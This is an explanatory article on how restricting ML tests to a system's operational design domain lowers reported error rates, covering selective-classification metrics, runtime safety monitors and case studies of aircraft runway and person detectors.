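# Why machine-learning systems score better when tested only inside their operating domain

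## What is an operating domain, and who decides whether an input is inside it?

An operating domain, which engineers also call an operational design domain (ODD), is the stated set of conditions under which a machine-learning system, or one component of it, should work. An airport shuttle's domain may be a single closed track. The domain of software that finds runways in camera images may be clear days and normal approaches. Developers often test such systems only on inputs from inside the domain. The error rate they measure can then be far lower than the rate across all the inputs the system receives in use, and by itself it doesn't show how the system performs on the inputs they left out.

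The German Aerospace Center tested a system of this kind for air taxis. An object detector searches images from an onboard camera for people on the landing pad, and the landing is stopped if it detects anyone. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes test flights in which a drone stood in for the taxi and puppets stood in for the people. The team flew in daylight and good weather over one airfield, at Cochstedt in Germany. It kept the drone to a small part of the airfield, partly for safety and partly because the ground there gives a uniform background. The researchers note that grass, trees, streets, cars and houses in the images make training and image processing harder. Night, rain and a landing pad beside a busy street are all outside the domain, so the flights provide no evidence about how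 the system would perform in those conditions.

### From cars to aircraft

The idea comes from the car industry. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) revises J3016, a 2014 standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). It defines the operational design domain as the operating conditions for which the maker designed a system or feature, which can include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. One example is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, by daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a feature for motorways in slow traffic, fair weather and good road condition. All the conditions must hold at once, so a motorway with badly worn lane markings is outside that feature's domain even in fair weather.

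A driving-automation level is a poor measure of a system's ability unless the operating domain is also given. Shuttles on enclosed courses have run at Level 4, with no human backup, for decades, because physical barriers keep almost everything unexpected off the track. A Level 3 system, which hands over to a person when it reaches its limits, has a much harder technical task if it drives on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather. SAE International therefore pairs the level with the domain and calls the pair a usage specification. An error rate needs to be reported with its domain for the same reason.

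The manufacturer sets the domain, usually to match what the technology can do, though SAE International notes in a footnote that revenue and risk management may also play a part. Torens and colleagues set theirs based on the training data they had and engineering judgment. Who decides whether a car is inside its domain at a given moment depends on the level of driving automation. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver judges when to switch the feature on or off. At Levels 3 and 4, the automated system makes that judgment. It must not engage outside its domain, and it must detect when it is about to leave.

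The boundary of an operating domain is not always sharp. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 3 motorway feature requires clearly visible lane lines. The lines fade for a short stretch, and the feature keeps driving by using a digital map, other sensors or the vehicle ahead. Later the lines fade for longer, and the feature alerts the person to take over. A tester who sorted the recording afterwards by the written condition, visible lane lines, would put both stretches outside the domain, even though the feature handled the short one as if it were inside.

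The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted the idea for aircraft in its first guidance on machine learning, published in December 2021. Torens and colleagues trace the term's first use in aviation to that guidance. In the second issue, from 2024, EASA distinguishes two domains. The *operational domain* is the set of conditions under which the whole system should do its job. The *operational design domain* applies to the machine-learning component, which EASA calls the AI/ML constituent. The constituent is a collection of hardware and software that contains at least one machine-learning model, together with the steps that prepare the model's inputs and process its outputs.

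Aviation engineers documented operating conditions before machine learning, but EASA says this practice is not formal enough for machine learning and that aircraft-level descriptions lack the detail developers need to choose training data. The component's domain therefore lists operating parameters with their ranges, the distribution of values within those ranges, and any dependence of one range on another. EASA expects developers to define both domains but gives no further guidance on how. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, tries to fill this gap with a tabular language.

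The two domains can differ a good deal. For example, Torens and colleagues set quite different limits for their drone and for its person detector.

| | Whole aircraft (operational domain) | Person detector (operational design domain) |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |
| Area | Cochstedt airfield | Four partly overlapping zones on the airfield, depending on the phase of the mission |

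The detector's limits depend on its images. A person covers fewer pixels from higher up, speed blurs the picture, and a tilted camera shows people from an unfamiliar angle. A drone at 80 metres is therefore inside its own domain while its detector is outside. The same is true during the last 20 metres of every landing. Readers of a test described as "in-domain" therefore need to know which system or component the domain belongs to.

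*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, gives an example that extends the division from the component down to the model. It starts from a flight envelope, the range of altitudes and speeds at which an aircraft may fly. Suppose a machine-learning component works during take-off, and its specified domain runs from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above, at speeds up to Mach 0.4 (four-tenths of the speed of sound). The developers have too little data on take-offs below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and up, and the component has to handle lower airports in some other way. Operators then put the system into cargo aircraft, which are heavier and often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so the domain as operated now reaches perhaps Mach 0.5. Testers who followed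 the specification exactly and stayed within its domain would miss part of ordinary use.

### Operating domain, training distribution and model scope

The operating domain is easy to confuse with two other sets of inputs. An input is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same statistical distribution as the training data. It is in the *model scope* if this particular model gets it right. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares the three. People specify the operating domain, while the training data determine which inputs are in-distribution. The model scope depends on the finished model, so two models with the same training data will have different scopes. Nobody can list a model's scope in full, since that would require knowing the right answer for every possible input.

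Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain. A rare European sign that turns up in only a few training images is inside the domain, because the car may well meet it, but the training data barely cover it and the model may not have learned it. Hodge and colleagues also describe a sign that the model fails to learn because developers tuned the training settings for the best overall score. If the training images contained plenty of examples of that sign, it is inside the domain and in-distribution, and still outside the model scope. Dario and colleagues call this an in-distribution error. (Usage varies: Hodge and colleagues count such gaps in the model as "out-of-distribution" too.)

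An input can also be in-distribution but outside the operating domain. Dario and colleagues had 12,212 synthetic training images of runways, but only 7,868 of them, about 64 percent, showed the runway from within the "landing cone", the range of positions and angles of a normal approach. They removed the other 4,344 images before training. If they had kept them, those images would have been in the model's training distribution but outside its operating domain. They say they chose to keep the in-distribution set wholly inside the operating domain because safety authorities recommend that developers specify the domain first and then collect training data to represent it. This is a sensible rule, but a tester cannot assume that other developers followed it. EASA's definition makes the distinction slightly less clear, because it includes the distribution of values in a component's domain as well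 as their range.

### Two ways to restrict a test

To test a system only inside its domain, the inputs inside it must be separated from those outside. The tester can do this beforehand, using metadata, such as the place and time of each input, or labels that people have added to the data. Alternatively, a component called a monitor can accept or reject each input or output while the system runs, and the tester then counts errors only on what the monitor accepted.

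The runway images show how sorting by metadata works, in this case on training data. Each image came with six numbers describing the aircraft's position and attitude. Dario and colleagues compared each number with a permitted range, such as 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the approach or a roll of at most 10 degrees to either side. Their written operating domain also required clear daylight, no fog or rain, distinctive runway markings and an unobstructed view of the runway. The image set held no information on weather, so the researchers used the landing cone, defined by the six ranges, to represent the whole domain. Sorting by metadata is limited by what the records contain and by which conditions the domain's description lists. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that satisfy every parameter in a domain's description but would fall outside the domain if the description included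 one more parameter.

A monitor has to work without labels. It can test for the operating domain by checking sensor readings, such as a satellite position, against the domain's written limits. It can test for the training distribution by comparing simple properties of an image, such as brightness, with their spread in the training data. It can test for the model scope by looking for signs of error in the model's internal values and outputs. All three checks will let through some inputs that they should have stopped and reject some that the model would have got right. Dario and colleagues added artificial fog to runway images without changing the position data. Fog is outside their stated domain, but a monitor that checks only the aircraft's position and attitude cannot reject an image for being foggy.

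When the tester sorts the data beforehand, the result leaves out mistakes of this kind. The score carries over to service only if something in service excludes exactly the inputs that the tester excluded. The tester can use labels, weather records and as much time as the job takes, while a car must decide from its own sensors as it moves. Hodge and colleagues warn that recognising when a system has left its domain is not simple in complex environments. At Levels 1 and 2, SAE International's scheme makes the driver responsible for this, even when the driver neglects it.

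Testers can avoid the assumption by running the monitor during the test, as long as they give it the inputs it would receive in real use, including a realistic proportion from outside the domain. If the data has already been cleaned, the monitor has little to reject, so the test doesn't show its failures.

*Coverage* is the share of all inputs that a system accepts and answers. If a monitor had applied the landing-cone rule to the 12,212 runway images, its coverage would have been 64 percent. When a system can reject inputs, its error rate is hard to interpret without its coverage, because a system that accepts only easy inputs can reach a low error rate with a mediocre model. If the test data was sorted beforehand, readers cannot work out the coverage unless the tester reports how many inputs the sorting removed and how common such inputs are in use.

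The *fallback* is whatever handles an input that a monitor rejects, whether that is a person, a simpler system, a stop or a repeat test. In a Level 3 car, it is a person, who has to respond in time. A Level 4 car has to bring itself to a stable stop, which may be in its lane or out of the flow of traffic. SAE International calls this a minimal risk condition. For aircraft, Torens and colleagues build on an industry standard in which a monitor switches control from the complex function to a recovery function. The person or device that takes over can also make errors. SAE International allows for a Level 3 user who does not react, in which case the car might, for example, stop in its lane.

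## How does leaving inputs out change the measured error rate?

A model's error rate on everything it receives is a weighted average of its error rates inside and outside the operating domain. If *c* is the share of inputs that fall inside the domain, then

total error rate = *c* × in-domain error rate + (1 − *c*) × out-of-domain error rate

An in-domain test measures only the in-domain rate. Subtracting that rate from both sides shows how far the test result is from the total:

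total error rate − in-domain error rate = (1 − *c*) × (out-of-domain error rate − in-domain error rate)

The gap depends on the share of inputs that the test left out and on how much worse the model does on them.

Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs. Of these, 90,000 are inside its domain, and the model gets 1 percent of them wrong, which makes 900 errors. The other 10,000 are outside, and there it gets 30 percent wrong, which makes 3,000 errors. The total is 3,900 errors, or 3.9 percent, while an in-domain test would report 1.0 percent. The gap of 2.9 percentage points is 0.1 × 29, as the formula requires. (The next section turns to measured rates.)

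### When the gap is large, nil or negative

The gap grows as more inputs come from outside the domain. If the outside share in this example doubles to 20 percent, perhaps because a foggy season begins, the total error rate rises to 6.8 percent. The model and its in-domain error rate of 1.0 percent haven't changed, so repeating the in-domain test would not show the increase.

The gap is zero if every input is inside the domain, or if the model does equally well on both sides of the boundary. The gap is negative if the outside inputs are easier. In the example, an outside error rate of 0.5 percent would make the total 0.95 percent, slightly better than the in-domain figure. This can happen because people don't always draw the boundary where the model starts to fail. The safety limit on the Cochstedt drone flights, for example, may not be where the detector gets worse. The same is true of the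 edge of the training distribution. Dario and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model can succeed on some inputs unlike its training data.

For very reliable systems, the gap between the in-domain and total error rates can be small in percentage points but large as a ratio. Suppose a model makes one error per 100,000 inputs inside its domain, one input in 1,000 comes from outside, and the model gets 30 percent of those wrong. The gap is 0.03 percentage points, but the total error rate is about 31 times the in-domain rate, because nearly all the errors come from the inputs that the test left out.

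A tester who knows *c* can put limits on the total error rate without testing outside the domain, because the out-of-domain error rate must lie between 0 and 100 percent. In the first example, the total must be between 0.9 and 10.9 percent. That range is wide, but the in-domain error rate alone gives no upper limit. To narrow the range, the tester has to show that fewer inputs fall outside the domain, or test some of those that do.

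### Error rates for a system with a monitor

Now add a monitor that accepts exactly the 90,000 in-domain inputs and rejects the rest. (A later section reworks the example with an imperfect monitor.) Coverage is 90 percent, and the 900 errors on accepted inputs now give two different error rates, depending on what one divides them by:

accepted-input error rate = errors on accepted inputs ÷ accepted inputs = 900 ÷ 90,000 = 1.0 percent

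undetected-error rate = errors on accepted inputs ÷ all inputs = 900 ÷ 100,000 = 0.9 percent

A selective classifier is a model that can reject inputs on which its confidence is low. Its undetected-error rate is the share of all inputs that it accepts and misclassifies. This equals its error rate on accepted inputs multiplied by its coverage, which is the share of inputs it accepts. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call the error rate on accepted inputs selective risk and the undetected-error rate generalised risk.

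The accepted-input error rate is the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the system accepted the input. A patient whose scan the software has just accepted would want to know this figure. The undetected-error rate is the probability, across all inputs, that the system accepts an input and answers it wrongly. A hospital could use it to estimate how many of its next 100,000 scans will be accepted and given a wrong answer.

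Neither rate includes failures on the 10,000 rejected inputs. If the fallback fails on 5 percent of them, that adds 500 failures, bringing the system's total to 1,400.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored error rate | 3,900 ÷ 100,000 | 3.9% |
| Accepted-input error rate | 900 ÷ 90,000 | 1.0% |
| Undetected-error rate | 900 ÷ 100,000 | 0.9% |
| System failure rate | (900 + 500) ÷ 100,000 | 1.4% |
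| Availability cost | 7,000 ÷ 100,000 | 7.0% |

More than a third of the system's failures come from inputs the model never answered. Rejecting these inputs is still worthwhile, since the model would have got 3,000 of them wrong. If the fallback failed on more than 30 percent of the rejected inputs, the monitor would make the system less safe, but the accepted-input and undetected-error rates would not change.

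The availability cost comes from the 7,000 rejected inputs that the model would have got right. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring it alongside the hazard that a monitor removes (its "safety gain") and the hazard that remains. The safety gain and the remaining hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored model. If every error is equally hazardous and every rejection is safe, the monitor in the example removes 3.0 of the original 3.9 points and leaves 0.9.

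Those are strong assumptions. Guerin and colleagues point out that missing a pedestrian on the road is more dangerous than missing one on the pavement. They also object that coverage and selective risk don't account for the harm a wrong rejection can do, such as when a car brakes hard on a motorway for no reason and causes a crash. Their own measures therefore score what happens to the whole system after each prediction. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes one way to find this out. The tester runs the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor, then counts the dangerous events it prevented and its unnecessary interventions.

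### How each rate can mislead

A system can have a low accepted-input error rate because it answers very few questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare two hypothetical language models in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. The first answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of those right. The second answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent of those right. The first has the lower accepted-input error rate, 1 percent against 10, but it correctly answers fewer than 5 questions in 100, compared with 72 for the second. The second model might also reach 99 percent if it answered only the 5 percent of questions it was most confident about.

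Coverage alone doesn't show which inputs the system answered, and those may be the ones where people needed it least. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) discusses software that estimates from a scan whether a patient will develop lung cancer. A selective model may answer only when the outcome is clear, and those predictions are less useful to radiologists.

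If a system rejects every input, its error rate on accepted inputs is zero divided by zero, so researchers have to choose a value. *CHASE* (2026), which presents a method for rejecting ambiguous inputs, sets the error rate to 0, while Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, set the accuracy to 0, or an error rate of 100 percent.

The undetected-error rate has a different weakness. It falls whenever a system rejects more inputs, even if it picks them at random. Imagine a monitor that rejects half of the 100,000 inputs by tossing a coin. About 1,950 of the 3,900 errors remain, so the undetected-error rate drops from 3.9 to 1.95 percent. The accepted-input error rate stays at 3.9 percent because the monitor cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues make this point about the "hallucination rate", the share of all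 questions in a test that a language model answers wrongly.

The same weakness affects scores based on a count of accepted errors. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a system that classifies clinical notes and defers doubtful cases for review. One of its scores, "risk reduction", is the proportion of the model's errors that the checking step keeps out of the accepted cases. Deferring cases at random gives a risk reduction equal to the deferral rate on average, so deferring half of them would give about 50 percent. A useful monitor has to do better than that, and the paper also defines coverage and a deferral rate, which make the comparison possible. The monitor in the 100,000-input example rejects 10 percent of inputs and removes 77 percent of the errors, far more than the 10 percent expected from random rejection.

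The remedy for both problems is to compare systems at the same coverage. Zhang and colleagues do so and derive a formula for what can then differ. If the monitor leaves the model's answers as they are, their formula is the decomposition from the start of this section, rearranged:

accepted-input error rate = (unmonitored error rate − (1 − coverage) × error rate on rejected inputs) ÷ coverage

With the numbers above, the error rate on accepted inputs is (3.9 − 0.1 × 30) ÷ 0.9, or 1.0 percent. The full formula has one more term for training that changes the model's answers. At a fixed coverage, a system can lower its error rate on accepted inputs only by making fewer errors across all inputs or by rejecting more wrong answers in place of correct ones.

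*We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026), a study of automated code review, credits Chow with establishing the relation between errors and rejections in 1970, and El-Yaniv and Wiener with naming it the risk-coverage trade-off in 2010.

### The risk-coverage curve

Many monitors give each prediction a confidence score and accept the prediction if its score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the coverage, so one system can have a different accepted-input error rate at each threshold. A *risk-coverage curve* plots these error rates on the vertical axis against coverage on the horizontal axis.

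To draw the curve, a tester ranks the test inputs from the most confident prediction to the least, then calculates the error rate when the system accepts only the first input, the first two, the first three and so on. At the right-hand end the system accepts every input, so the curve meets the unmonitored error rate. If the confidence score is good, the errors are near the bottom of the ranking and the curve stays close to zero for most of its length. If the score is random, the curve is roughly flat at the unmonitored rate.

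A measured error rate is unreliable when it rests on very few accepted predictions. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) warns against interpreting an error rate based on fewer than 50. With 50 accepted predictions, one more error raises the rate by two percentage points.

A developer can choose the coverage a system needs and read the error rate off the curve, or choose an error rate and read off the coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) takes the second approach with software that identifies molecules from mass spectra. It sets a target error rate and reports how many predictions the system can accept while meeting it. But the curves of different systems can cross, so the best system at one coverage may not be the best at another. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a rejection policy that is ahead at coverages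 of 50 to 70 percent and behind at 80 percent.

### The dispute over a single score

Researchers who compare many methods usually want one number per curve. The most common is the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC), which averages the accepted-input error rate over all coverages, so lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) interprets AURC as an estimate of the accepted-input error rate expected when the target coverage is picked at random, with every value equally likely.

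Traub and colleagues argue that the accepted-input error rate is the wrong thing to average, because it describes predictions that a system has already accepted at one particular threshold. To judge a method across all thresholds, they propose averaging the undetected-error rate, which is the probability that any input, including one the system may reject, ends in an undetected error. They call this average the *area under the generalised risk-coverage curve* (AUGRC).

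Confident errors affect the two areas very differently. If exactly one of ten predictions is wrong, the average of each error rate over the ten possible coverages depends on where that error falls in the confidence ranking.

| Position of the error | Average accepted-input error rate (AURC) | Average undetected-error rate (AUGRC) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (most confident) | 29.3% | 10% |
| 2nd | 19.3% | 9% |
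| 9th | 2.1% | 2% |
| 10th (least confident) | 1.0% | 1% |

Moving the error from first to second place improves the AURC by 10 points, while moving it from ninth to tenth improves it by about one. Each move improves the AUGRC by exactly one point. The AURC changes most at the top because an error in first place makes the error rate on accepted inputs 100 percent when the system accepts one prediction, 50 percent when it accepts two, and so on.

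Traub and colleagues think this gives too much weight to a few confident errors, and they show that it can give the better system a worse score. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they compared two combinations of training method and confidence score. One was more accurate and ranked its errors better, yet the AURC favoured the other. The better combination made 446 errors, and the four most confident of them caused the first four peaks in its curve. The images behind the most confident errors were highly ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so mistakes in the test labels may strongly affect the AURC.

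Two quantities fully determine the AUGRC. One is the accuracy with nothing rejected. The other is the AUROC, which here means the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and ½ for a random one. The formula is

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

AUGRC is half the probability that, for two inputs drawn at random, the model either gets both wrong or gets one wrong with more confidence than it has in the correct prediction. With the 3.9 percent error rate from the example, a random confidence score gives an AUGRC of 1.95 percent and a perfect one gives 0.08 percent. AUGRC always lies between 0 and 50 percent. Neither lower accuracy nor a lower AUROC ever improves it, so the reversal on CIFAR-10 cannot happen with AUGRC.

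Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence-scoring methods on six image data sets, among them wildlife photographs, tissue samples and house numbers. They resampled each test set 500 times to check that the rankings were stable. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six data sets. The choice of measure can therefore change a researcher's shortlist, but this result doesn't show which shortlist is better. Some of the change also came from tuning, because the researchers used each measure to select some of the training settings for its own ranking. The two measures agreed more closely on first place. Before resampling, the top method under AURC also ranked first or tied for first under AUGRC on all six data sets.

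*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) still calls AURC the foremost measure for selective classifiers. It proves that AURC equals an error rate in which each error has a weight of −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of inputs on which the model is no more confident than on the misclassified one. The weights average 1. An error at the middle of the confidence ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6, about 6.6 times as much. The corresponding ratio in AUGRC is about two. Zhou and colleagues consider the weighted form of AURC useful because developers can train a model to reduce it directly. They also show that estimates from small samples are biased, although the bias shrinks as the sample grows.

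Whether the extra weight is a fault depends on how people will use the system. An error at the top of the ranking is a good reason for concern if they plan to accept only the most confident few percent of predictions, but not if they plan to accept 90 percent, in which case AUGRC is the more suitable measure. Traub and colleagues' argument also rests partly on their choice of AUROC to define a good ranking. A researcher who thinks confident errors should count for more could reject that definition, and with it the claim that AURC gives the wrong result in the CIFAR-10 comparison.

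Recent papers use both AURC and AUGRC. Zhang and colleagues describe AURC as the usual summary, while *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026), on choosing between models with few labelled examples, uses AUGRC. Both areas also depend on details that papers may leave out. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* notes that the method of adding up the area between neighbouring points can change which model scores better. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) recommends AURC but reports that part of the curve can be missing near zero coverage. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier result on language models, but the original paper had not stated the coverage range for its AURC. The reproduction therefore computed the area over the full range and up to 73.7 percent coverage. The original claim, that one signal beat all the low-compute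 alternatives, failed in general over both ranges, though for one model on one test set it held over the shorter range only.

AUGRC adds little to AUROC when the confidence scores being compared come from the same model, because accuracy is then identical and both metrics must rank the scores in the same order. For this reason, *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis and related tasks, does not count AUGRC as independent evidence. In one of the study's comparisons, one score did better over the whole curve while the other was 8.2 percentage points ahead at the chosen operating point, but there were too few data to settle either result.

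Traub and colleagues intend AUGRC for developing and comparing methods. For an application with a fixed threshold, they accept the usual practice of reporting the error rate at that threshold. A finished system with a monitor has a fixed threshold, so its safety evidence should give the error rate and coverage there. AUGRC is of little help in this case because it averages over thresholds the system will never use.

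### What limits a selective classifier

A perfect confidence score would rank every correct prediction above every wrong one. In the 100,000-input example, the system could then accept 96,100 inputs without an error. The domain monitor accepts 90,000, including 900 errors. Rabanser and Papernot study how much less accurate a real system is than this ideal one when both accept the same share of inputs, and they prove an upper limit on the difference by adding up several sources of error.

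Some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best possible model would get some of them wrong. The model may also be too simple for the task, or its confidence score may rank wrong answers above right ones. A small test set adds random variation, and halving that variation takes four times as much data. The remaining difference comes from imperfect training and from inputs in use that differ from the training data. These sources affect one another (a larger model often ranks its errors better too), and Rabanser and Papernot warn that one can't always assign the difference to a single cause. They tested mainly on synthetic data and images.

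Rabanser and Papernot's most practical finding is about calibration, which adjusts confidence scores so that, for example, predictions scored at 80 percent are right 80 percent of the time. If calibration keeps the predictions in the same order, it cannot change the error rate on accepted inputs at a given coverage, because the system still accepts the same inputs, even though developers often expect calibration to improve a monitor. Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling, a common form of calibration that changes the order only slightly, with three neural networks on the CIFAR-100 image set. It made the scores much more accurate as probabilities but left the distance from the ideal curve almost unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the distance most, because it changed the order. They measured the distance with a variant of AURC, so confident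 errors weigh heavily in these results too.

Zhang and colleagues studied the same question in language models. They compared models trained to recognise when to decline a question with ordinary models whose less confident answers a separate program withheld. At the same coverage, the trained models had lower error rates, but they were no better at choosing which questions to decline than the separate program was with its strongest confidence score. Averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3 percent of the questions the trained models declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. The figure for the separate program was 84.6 percent with the strongest confidence score and 59.5 percent with the simplest. The trained models' remaining advantage over the program with the strongest score came from answering more questions correctly. So once a confidence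 score is good, improving the model itself may reduce the accepted-input error rate more than improving the monitor.

A risk-coverage curve drawn from in-domain data may be too optimistic outside the domain, where a monitor has the most errors to catch. Rabanser and Papernot tested models on increasingly distorted CIFAR-10 photographs, and a cancer detector on tissue images from a different hospital system. As the distortions grew, the accuracy of the accepted predictions fell further below the ideal, because the models became confident in wrong answers. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), on systems that learn by imitating demonstrations, reviews results showing that no guarantee can hold under every possible change in the inputs unless researchers make assumptions about the change or let the system decline some inputs.

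## How large is the difference in tests of aircraft vision systems?

The difference varied widely between two tests of aircraft vision systems. In a test of software that finds runways, leaving out images from outside the operating domain lowered the error rate by only 0.6 percentage points. In the flight tests at Cochstedt, leaving out such images reduced the share of people the detector missed from 49 percent to 13 percent. Both results depend heavily on which out-of-domain images the researchers chose to include.

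### Finding runways in synthetic images

Dario and colleagues tested one step of a landing aid that works out an aircraft's position from camera images. In this step, software finds the runway and draws a rectangle around it. They took a pretrained copy of YOLOv5-n, a small and fast version of a common object detector, and trained it further on 6,410 images of 22 runways, all seen from within the landing cone. They tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways, some seen from outside the cone. Each test image contains exactly one runway.

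An image counts as wrong if the detector misses the runway or marks something else as one. The detector's rectangle matches the true one if their overlap score, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is high enough. Many tests require a score of 0.5, but Dario and colleagues require 0.7 because the task is safety-critical. A rectangle of the right size fails at 0.7 if it is more than about 18 percent of its width too far to one side, compared with a third of its width at 0.5. In some of the "wrong" images, the detector may therefore have found the runway but marked its position too inaccurately to count.

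By this standard the detector was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images. The paper also reports a recall of 78.1 percent, meaning the detector found that share of the runways. Since each image contains one runway, the error rate should be at least 21.9 percent. A different confidence setting might explain the mismatch. The results for the monitors are all based on the 20.2 percent figure, so they are consistent with one another.

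The researchers added three monitors, which check each image in turn:

- The domain monitor applies the landing-cone limits, on the assumption that satellite positioning and motion sensors supply the aircraft's position and attitude in flight.
- The distribution monitor measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images.
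- The model-scope monitor runs after the detector and examines the values in its last internal layer. Beforehand, the researchers collected these values for correct detections on the training images, sorted them into groups and recorded the range of each group. In use, the monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside every group's range.

The researchers left incorrect detections out of the model-scope monitor's training data, following *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), which found that removing erroneous examples produces better monitors.

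The first two columns of figures below come from the paper. The last three are derived from its results and don't appear in it.

| Monitors in use | Undetected-error rate | Availability cost | Coverage (derived) | Accepted-input error rate (derived) | Undetected-error rate with random rejection at the same coverage (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 100% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
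| Domain | 15.6% | 15.9% | 79.5% | 19.6% | 16.1% |
| Distribution | 16.1% | 15.0% | 80.9% | 19.9% | 16.3% |
| Model scope | 16.2% | 6.6% | 89.4% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| Domain and distribution | 12.7% | 27.5% | 65.1% | 19.5% | 13.2% |
| Domain and model scope | 12.7% | 20.3% | 72.3% | 17.6% | 14.6% |
| Distribution and model scope | 13.1% | 20.2% | 72.7% | 18.0% | 14.7% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 17.7% | 12.0% |

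With all three monitors, the undetected-error rate falls by nearly half, from 20.2 to 10.5 percent of all images. But the monitors reject 40.8 percent of the images, and the detector was right on about three-quarters of those. Of the roughly 1,310 images the system accepts, about 232 are wrong, or 17.7 percent. Rejecting the same share of images at random would have lowered the undetected-error rate to 12.0 percent. So answering less often accounts for 8.2 points of the 9.7-point fall, and choosing which images to reject accounts for the other 1.5.

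Used on its own, the domain monitor accepts exactly the images from inside the cone, so the error rate on the images it accepts is the in-domain rate. That rate is 19.6 percent, compared with 20.2 percent for all images and 22.4 percent for the images it rejects. The 2.8-point difference between accepted and rejected images could easily be due to chance, because only about 450 test images come from outside the cone. Images of the same runway also resemble one another, which makes the uncertainty even larger.

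The model-scope monitor is better at rejecting images that the model gets wrong. It rejects only 10.6 percent of images, and the model is wrong on 37.7 percent of those, nearly twice its overall error rate. Adding the domain monitor lowers the error rate on accepted images from 18.1 to 17.6 percent. Adding the distribution monitor as well reduces coverage from 72.3 to 59.2 percent but leaves that error rate unchanged, so its extra rejections on these undamaged images are no better than random ones.

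The three monitors together catch 9.7 points of error, which Dario and colleagues consider close to the 12.7-point sum of what each catches alone. They conclude that the monitors complement each other. Near-additive gains show that the monitors reject different images, but not that any of them is good at finding errors. Monitors that rejected images at random, independently of each other and at the same three rates, would also have near-additive gains. They would catch 4.1, 3.9 and 2.1 points of error separately, 10.1 in total, and about 8.6 together.

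The study did not include a fallback, so the failure rate of the whole system can't be calculated from it. The table does show that the whole system would fail more often than the detector alone if the fallback failed on more than about 24 percent of the images that the three monitors reject. A pilot looking out of the window in clear daylight would presumably fail much less often than that, but someone would have to take over for two images in every five. Dario and colleagues say that availability is still too low for safety-critical systems.

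### Why the in-domain error rate is hardly lower

Of the test images, 20.5% came from outside the cone, enough to cause a large gap if the detector had failed on them. But it scored only 2.8 points lower there than inside, so the gap is 0.205 × 2.8, or about 0.6 points.

One reason is that the limits of the cone describe how aircraft normally land, and this detector doesn't necessarily start to fail there. An image taken at a roll of 11 degrees is outside the domain, but it looks much like one taken at 9 degrees, which is inside. The detector had no training images from outside the cone and apparently didn't need them to handle most of the outside images in this test.

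Many of the hard images are probably inside the cone too. It extends 3 nautical miles from the runway, and at that distance the runway is so small in the picture that an error of a few pixels can bring the overlap score below 0.7. The detector also learned from only 22 runways, and every runway in the test was new to it, in images from both sides of the boundary. Dario and colleagues don't break the errors down by distance or by runway, so these are only plausible causes.

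The test also left out many of the conditions that make operating outside this domain difficult. All the test images are synthetic views made with Google Earth Studio, and none show bad weather. The published image set includes some real landing footage, but the researchers dropped it because they had trained the detector only on synthetic images. "Outside the domain" therefore means a wrong position or angle in otherwise good conditions. In service it would also include fog, rain and darkness, and the gap could be much larger.

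### How a perfect score can hide a useless system

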